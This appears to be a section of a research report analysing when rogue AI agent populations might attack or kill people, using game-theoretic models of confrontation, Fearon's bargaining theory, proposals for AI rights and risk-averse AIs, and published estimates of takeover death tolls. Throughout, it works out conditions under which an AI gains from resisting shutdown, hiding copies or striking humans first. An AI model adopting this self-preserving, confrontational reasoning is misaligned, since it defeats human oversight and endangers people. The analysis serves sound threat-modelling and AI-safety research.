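A nuclear electromagnetic pulse or an internet shutdown would hit agents regardless of how they had behaved. An agent that saw one coming would gain nothing from restraint, and might attack first if it thought that could prevent the measure. The possibility of such a measure might still deter agents beforehand, but only if they believed governments would reserve it for a catastrophe.

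The 2021 blackouts in Texas killed about 250 people, even though most of the power was back within days. Electromagnetic pulses that disabled a whole country's grid for months could kill far more. Using them against agents that mostly commit fraud would almost certainly kill more people than it saved.

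## Does the incentive to harm grow or shrink as the agents gain power?

The incentive to kill people deliberately is probably strongest when the agents and humans are about equally powerful. As agents gain power, they become more likely to win a fight with people, which makes attacking more attractive, but they also have less to fear from people, which makes attacking less necessary. Deaths that the agents accept as a side effect may instead be most numerous when the agents are strongest.

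*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) sorts AI systems into three groups by power. People can reliably control low-power systems, whatever their goals. Moderate-power systems have some chance of escaping or ending human control but would risk a lot in an all-out conflict. High-power systems could reliably overpower humanity.

A weak agent that provokes defenders will probably lose everything. An agent about as strong as the defenders might win, and each side has reason to fear what the other will do later. A dominant agent doesn't need to fear people, so killing them would hardly make it safer. But it might still kill them through indifference, for example by building so much industry that the planet became uninhabitable.

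### A model of confrontation

Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, describes an AI that must choose between cooperating with people and permanently seizing control from them. The model has four variables:

- r is the reward the AI gets in each period it keeps running.
- γ, a number below 1, is how much it values each period compared with the one before. A patient AI has a γ close to 1.
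- p is the chance in each period that people shut it down.
- C is the one-off cost of confronting people, after which nobody can shut it down.

An AI that always cooperates can expect a total reward of r / (1 − γ(1 − p)). One that confronts people immediately can expect γr / (1 − γ) − C. If r is 1, confrontation is therefore the better choice when

C < γ / (1 − γ) − 1 / (1 − γ(1 − p))

With a discount factor γ of 0.99 and a 1% chance of shutdown per period, cooperation is worth 50.25 periods' reward to the AI, and confrontation is worth 99 minus the AI's losses from the conflict. The AI should confront people if those losses are below 48.75. With γ at 0.9 and a 10% chance of shutdown, the threshold falls to about 3.7. A very impatient AI, with γ at 0.5 and a 50% chance of shutdown, wouldn't confront people even if the conflict caused it no losses.

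Saklakov then considers how people would respond. If the AI would lose nothing by confronting them, people who know this have a reason to shut it down first, so peace can't last, though it can if a confrontation would leave the AI worse off.

The model assumes that confrontation always succeeds, that there is only one AI and one human authority, and that each knows the other's incentives. The AI in the model also has no other way to escape the risk of shutdown, although a real agent could hide or copy itself. "Confrontation" covers everything from disabling an off switch to using force, so the model doesn't show that the AI would kill anyone.

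Assuming that confrontation always succeeds hides the effect of power. If confrontation succeeds with probability s and failure destroys the AI, confrontation is worth sγr / (1 − γ) − C. The table uses invented values of s and p for the three stages, with γ = 0.99 and no cost of confrontation (C = 0).

| Stage | Chance of success | Chance of shutdown per period | Value of not attacking | Value of attacking |
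|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 2% | 1% | 50.3 | 2.0 |
| Near parity | 60% | 5% | 16.8 | 59.4 |
| Dominant | 99.9% | 0% | 100 | 98.9 |

The incentive rises and then falls as agents gain power. The dominant agent gains nothing from attacking because it is already safe. Other numbers would give the same pattern as long as agents become able to win while people can still threaten them. An agent that became impossible to find before it could win might skip the dangerous middle stage.

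The table also shows how a takedown campaign could change a weak agent's choice. If the campaign raised the agent's chance of shutdown from 1% to 50% per period, not attacking would be worth only 2.0, the same as attacking.

The pattern doesn't apply to an agent that wants people dead as an end in itself. Such an agent would become more dangerous at every stage, because it would have less reason to wait.

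### Why two rational sides might fight

Wars destroy things that both sides value, so there should usually be a settlement both would prefer to fighting. The political scientist James Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, illustrates this with two parties dividing $100. If they fight instead, each pays $20 and has an even chance of winning the whole sum. Fighting is worth $30 to each on average, so any split that gives each more than $30 is better for both. Fearon concludes that two main problems can prevent rational parties from reaching such a settlement.

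The first reason bargaining can fail is that each side has private information and an incentive to misrepresent it. If both were sure of winning, each would value fighting at $80, and no division of $100 could satisfy them both. They could tell each other how strong they are, but each would gain by exaggerating, so neither would have much reason to believe the other.

Fearon's example is the 1904 war between Russia and Japan. Russian leaders thought they would almost certainly win, while Japan's chief of staff thought Japan had an even chance of winning if it attacked immediately. Japan couldn't correct the Russians' mistake by explaining how it planned to win, because revealing the plan would have made it less likely to work.

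A rogue population's main strength might be thousands of hidden copies, but it couldn't prove they existed without helping defenders find them. Defenders who thought they had already found nearly all the copies would see no reason to offer a deal. The agents might then attack to show how strong they were, as Fearon thinks a rising state might.

The second problem is that the parties may be unable to trust each other's promises. Fearon imagines two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than fight a duel. But each would most like to shoot the other in the back, and there is no sheriff to stop them, so neither can believe the other's promise to keep the peace.

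A large advantage from striking first can prevent any peaceful division from lasting. If one side has a 70% chance of winning when it strikes first but only 30% when it strikes second, a peaceful division will last only if the two sides' combined costs of fighting are at least 40% of what is at stake. Fearon doubts that such advantages are often large enough to cause wars between states by themselves. They might be larger in a conflict with software, since defenders who acted before the agents noticed might be able to delete most of the copies at once.

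Promises can also fail because the balance of power is changing. Suppose defenders and agents are competing for computing resources that yield $1 million a year and are worth $10 million today if kept forever. Defenders have a 90% chance of winning a fight this year but only a 40% chance next year, and fighting costs them $2 million. Fighting now is worth $7 million to them (0.9 × $10 million − $2 million).

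If the defenders wait, the agents can give them at most the whole of this year's $1 million. Next year the agents will be strong enough to demand a better deal, leaving the defenders with only the $2 million that fighting would then be worth to them. That $2 million is worth $1.8 million today, so waiting is worth at most $2.8 million in total. Both sides would prefer a permanent deal that gave the defenders 80% of the income, but the agents can't be trusted to honour it once they are stronger. The defenders therefore attack. Agents that foresee this have a reason to attack first if they can.

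The rogue population, rather than people, could be the side losing ground. If it were stuck with old models while defenders' AI systems kept improving, it would have its own reason to fight before it was too late. That reason matters only if the population has a real chance of winning. A 2% chance of winning the same $10 million is worth $200,000, which wouldn't justify a fight that cost $2 million.

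### Could enforceable rights keep the peace?

Salib and Goldstein think the law can help with the problem of trust. They start with a game in which people and AIs each decide whether to attack the other. Attacking means trying to destroy or permanently disempower the other side, because a smaller attack would invite retaliation. The payoffs below are illustrative.

| | People attack | People don't attack |
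|---|---|---|
| AIs attack | 1,000 each | AIs 5,000, people 0 |
| AIs don't attack | AIs 0, people 5,000 | 3,000 each |

People and the AIs are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither attacked. The threat of legal punishment doesn't change the result, because the AIs already expect people to delete them.

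A legal right not to be deleted isn't a reliable solution either, according to Salib and Goldstein. It benefits AIs only at people's expense, so AIs might doubt that people would respect it for long. It can fail even if people respect it. AIs would need a payoff of more than 1,000 to prefer obedience to war, and people would need to keep more than 3,000 to prefer this arrangement to leaving the AIs alone. Both are possible when a one-sided attack yields 5,000, but not when it yields 3,999, because the two payoffs must total more than 4,000.

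They propose that AIs should instead be able to make contracts, own property and sue, as corporations can. A contract between humans and AIs not to destroy each other would be useless, since nobody would be left to enforce it. But courts could enforce ordinary bargains, such as trading computing power for medical research. If billions of these bargains made peace valuable enough, neither side would want to end it.

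Trade would make peace possible in this game but wouldn't guarantee it. If trade added 3,000 to each side's payoff from peace, peace would be worth 6,000, more than the 5,000 from a one-sided attack. But a side that expected an attack would do better by attacking, since it would get 1,000 instead of nothing. With these numbers, each side should keep the peace only if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to do the same.

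Fearon's gunslinger example is a harder objection. Repeated dealings usually encourage cooperation because anyone who cheats can be punished later, but a gunslinger who has been killed can't retaliate. The loss of trade would deter AIs that could destroy people in one attack only if future trade was worth more than everything the AIs could seize. Salib and Goldstein expect human labour to remain valuable to AIs even after AIs surpass people at every task, because AIs may have even better uses for their own time. If Salib and Goldstein are wrong, AIs would gain less from peace just as they became able to win a war.

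They also argue that trade avoids the danger of a declining side attacking early, because both sides gain from trading. But people who expected their share of those gains to keep shrinking might still prefer to fight while they could win.

The proposal would be hardest to apply to rogue populations. Salib and Goldstein treat AIs as a single player, but in a rogue population, a lineage that traded honestly might be unable to stop another from attacking, and people might then cancel the rights of both. An agent that took payment and disappeared under a new name would also be hard to sue. Enforceable rights might lead some agents to stop hiding and trade openly, but they would do little to restrain those that stayed hidden.

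### Paying agents that dislike risk

Another proposal is to make AIs less willing to gamble. In *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), the research organisation Forethought recommends training AIs so that each extra dollar matters less to them than the last. Such an AI might choose a guaranteed $40 over an even chance of $100 or nothing. For the same reason, it would prefer a modest but likely payment to a rebellion that might fail.

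One suggested measure of how much the AI values a sum of w dollars is

u(w) = 1 − e^(−0.01w)

The value can never exceed 1, so this AI values the whole universe barely more than $1,000. Suppose a rebellion has a 50% chance of success and the AI thinks there is a 51% chance people will pay what they promise. An offer of about $394, or roughly 10 cents a day when spread over time, is then enough to make it cooperate. An AI that disliked risk much less might need about $3.9 million, or around $1,000 a day, and an AI indifferent to risk would demand more than half the universe.

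This approach fails if the AI thinks it is more likely to win a rebellion than to be paid. It could therefore work for AIs near parity but not for one almost certain to win. It also fails if the AI doesn't trust people to pay, or if it is cautious in small gambles but not in very large ones. Researchers can't safely test that last possibility by offering an AI a real chance to take over the world. *Risk-Averse AIs* reports early experiments in which caution learned from small gambles carried over substantially, but imperfectly, to hypothetical gambles with enormous stakes.

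The proposal is meant for AIs whose developers pay them. A rogue agent would have no employer, and whoever released it could have trained the caution out of it. If the caution survived, it would weaken some of the motives for mass killing. An agent with the preferences above would value the proceeds of a $1,000 fraud almost as much as a $2.5 million fee for helping with a massacre, so it would choose whichever was more likely to succeed.

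Caution wouldn't stop a cornered agent from attacking if nobody had offered it anything and attacking gave it a better chance of survival than hiding. Defenders could change its decision with a small offer, but only if the agent believed them.

### What would a dominant AI do with people?

Several researchers have estimated how many people would die if AIs that didn't share human goals seized effectively all power. These estimates are personal judgements, since nobody has data on such an event. They also don't cover how likely a takeover is.

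In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt guesses that an AI takeover would kill about 50% of people on average, with about a 25% chance of human extinction. He calls the notes low-effort and very speculative, and divides the deaths among three causes.

The largest risk comes from industrial growth. AIs that expanded as fast as possible might boil the oceans or use up the materials that people need to live. Greenblatt thinks there is a 25% chance that this would kill a large share of humanity, including a 15% chance that it would kill everyone. The risk is no higher because keeping people alive would probably delay the AIs by less than a month and take less than a billionth of the resources they could eventually use. Even a very slight concern for people might therefore be enough to save them.

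The second cause is the takeover itself, because killing many people might help AIs win power or keep it. If industrial growth doesn't cause extinction, Greenblatt expects the takeover to kill about 25% of people on average, with a 5% chance of killing everyone. He thinks weaker AIs would probably kill a larger share, because they would find it harder to win any other way. The third cause is AIs that actively want to kill people, which he considers unlikely. He gives that an 8% chance of causing many deaths.

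Greenblatt agrees with Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, that all-powerful AIs with no reason at all to keep people alive would kill everyone, but Soares is much more doubtful that AIs would care enough about people to spare them. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, he argues that an indifferent AI would use the energy in living things as well as the sun's, even if there was far more energy elsewhere, because it could take both. He adds that people might build a rival superintelligence, and that killing them might be easier than watching them forever. Soares thinks that making an AI care even slightly about people is almost as hard as making it fully share human values.

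Paul Christiano replied that a takeover had roughly a 50% chance of causing billions of deaths, rather than a 99% chance. He estimated that killing people would increase an AI's resources by only about one part in a billion to one part in a trillion. Because the gain would be so small, even a tiny preference for or against human survival would decide whether the AI killed people. Another commenter argued that AIs would have enough resources to assign several superintelligent guards to every person, which would deal with the danger of a rival.

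Much of this dispute is about AI psychology. If an AI's preferences are a messy product of its training, as Christiano expects, it seems quite plausible that it would care a little about people. Soares thinks a powerful AI with some interest in people might replace them with something it liked better, which he would still count as killing them.

Christiano thought conflict between powerful AIs was the most likely reason humanity would die after a takeover. Delaying a few days to spare humans hardly matters to AIs that have already won, but it could be decisive for an AI fighting a rival of similar strength. He also thought weaker AIs would likely kill many people during a takeover, for instance by carrying out threats, and that some AIs might dislike humans or want to turn the Earth into a data centre.

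His first reason complicates the idea that the incentive to harm people falls once AIs are far stronger than humans. Those AIs can still be near parity with one another, which would bring back the reasons to strike first. Their targets would be other AIs, but people might be in the way.

### Half of humanity, or all of it?

The writer John Clark Levin objects that an average death toll of 50% suggests an outcome that would almost never happen. He expects a hostile superintelligence to kill either relatively few people or nearly everyone. He argues that people would fight back rather than let the oceans boil, and would either defeat the AI early or give it a reason to exterminate them. Hospitals, power grids and armies also limit deaths until they collapse, after which deaths rise very quickly. He compares this to airliner accidents, most of which kill nobody, though about half of the fatal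 ones kill everyone on board.

Levin gives a 29% chance that humanity will be wiped out or reduced to a tiny captive remnant, an 8% chance that superintelligence will kill between 1% and 99% of people, and a 63% chance that it will kill fewer than 1%. He says this implies that about 89% of people would die on average in a takeover. That figure seems to count almost none of the outcomes with few deaths as takeovers, which partly explains why it is so much higher than Greenblatt's. (If the middle group of outcomes killed half of humanity on average, the calculation would be (29 + 4) / 37, or 89%.)

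His argument is most convincing for an AI that quickly becomes overwhelmingly powerful. When no side is that strong, a disaster can kill many people without killing everyone. The Black Death killed perhaps a third to a half of Europe's population. A failed takeover by a weaker AI could also kill a great many people and leave most alive.

Levin's "few deaths" could still be tens of millions, since 1% of humanity is about 80 million people. This report counts a thousand or more deaths as mass casualties, so the disagreement over extinction matters much less here. Levin also doubts that a hostile superintelligence would carefully weigh costs and benefits, because when today's AIs defy people, they often seem to be in a confused or malicious persona. If he is right, an AI's power would not reliably predict whether it would kill.

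### Where would a rogue population sit?

A rogue population whose models are weaker than its pursuers' would probably be in the first stage. It might stay there even as its models improved, because its chance of winning depends on its strength relative to defenders, who would be improving too. Its ability to kill a thousand people depends much more on its absolute capability, so the agents could become able to cause mass casualties long before they had any hope of defeating humanity.

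Salib and Goldstein's game doesn't describe such agents well. They can't be reliably controlled, so they aren't low-power systems in that sense, but they also can't expect the 5,000 that goes to a successful attacker. With a 2% chance of winning, a one-sided attack would be worth 100 to them, far less than the 3,000 from peace. If people attacked them anyway, they would usually do better to hide than to fight back. They would still depend on people for electricity and hardware. Their strongest reasons to kill would be those of weak agents, such as making a threat believable or gambling on a crisis when about to be deleted.

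A population could reach the middle stage if a much better model leaked or if defenders stopped improving. It might also match the authorities in one small country while staying weak elsewhere. Attacking that country could then look worthwhile, at least to agents that didn't expect stronger countries to intervene.

The number of separate agents matters as well as their power. Greenblatt thinks that the more rogue AIs there are, the more likely it is that one of them would benefit from mass death, for example from a pandemic. If 30 lineages had different goals and circumstances, and each had a 5% chance of benefiting, the chance that at least one would benefit would be 79%. Copies with the same goals and circumstances would add much less to the risk. A lineage that benefited would still need the means to kill on that scale, and the others would have good reason to stop it, if they could find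 it in time.
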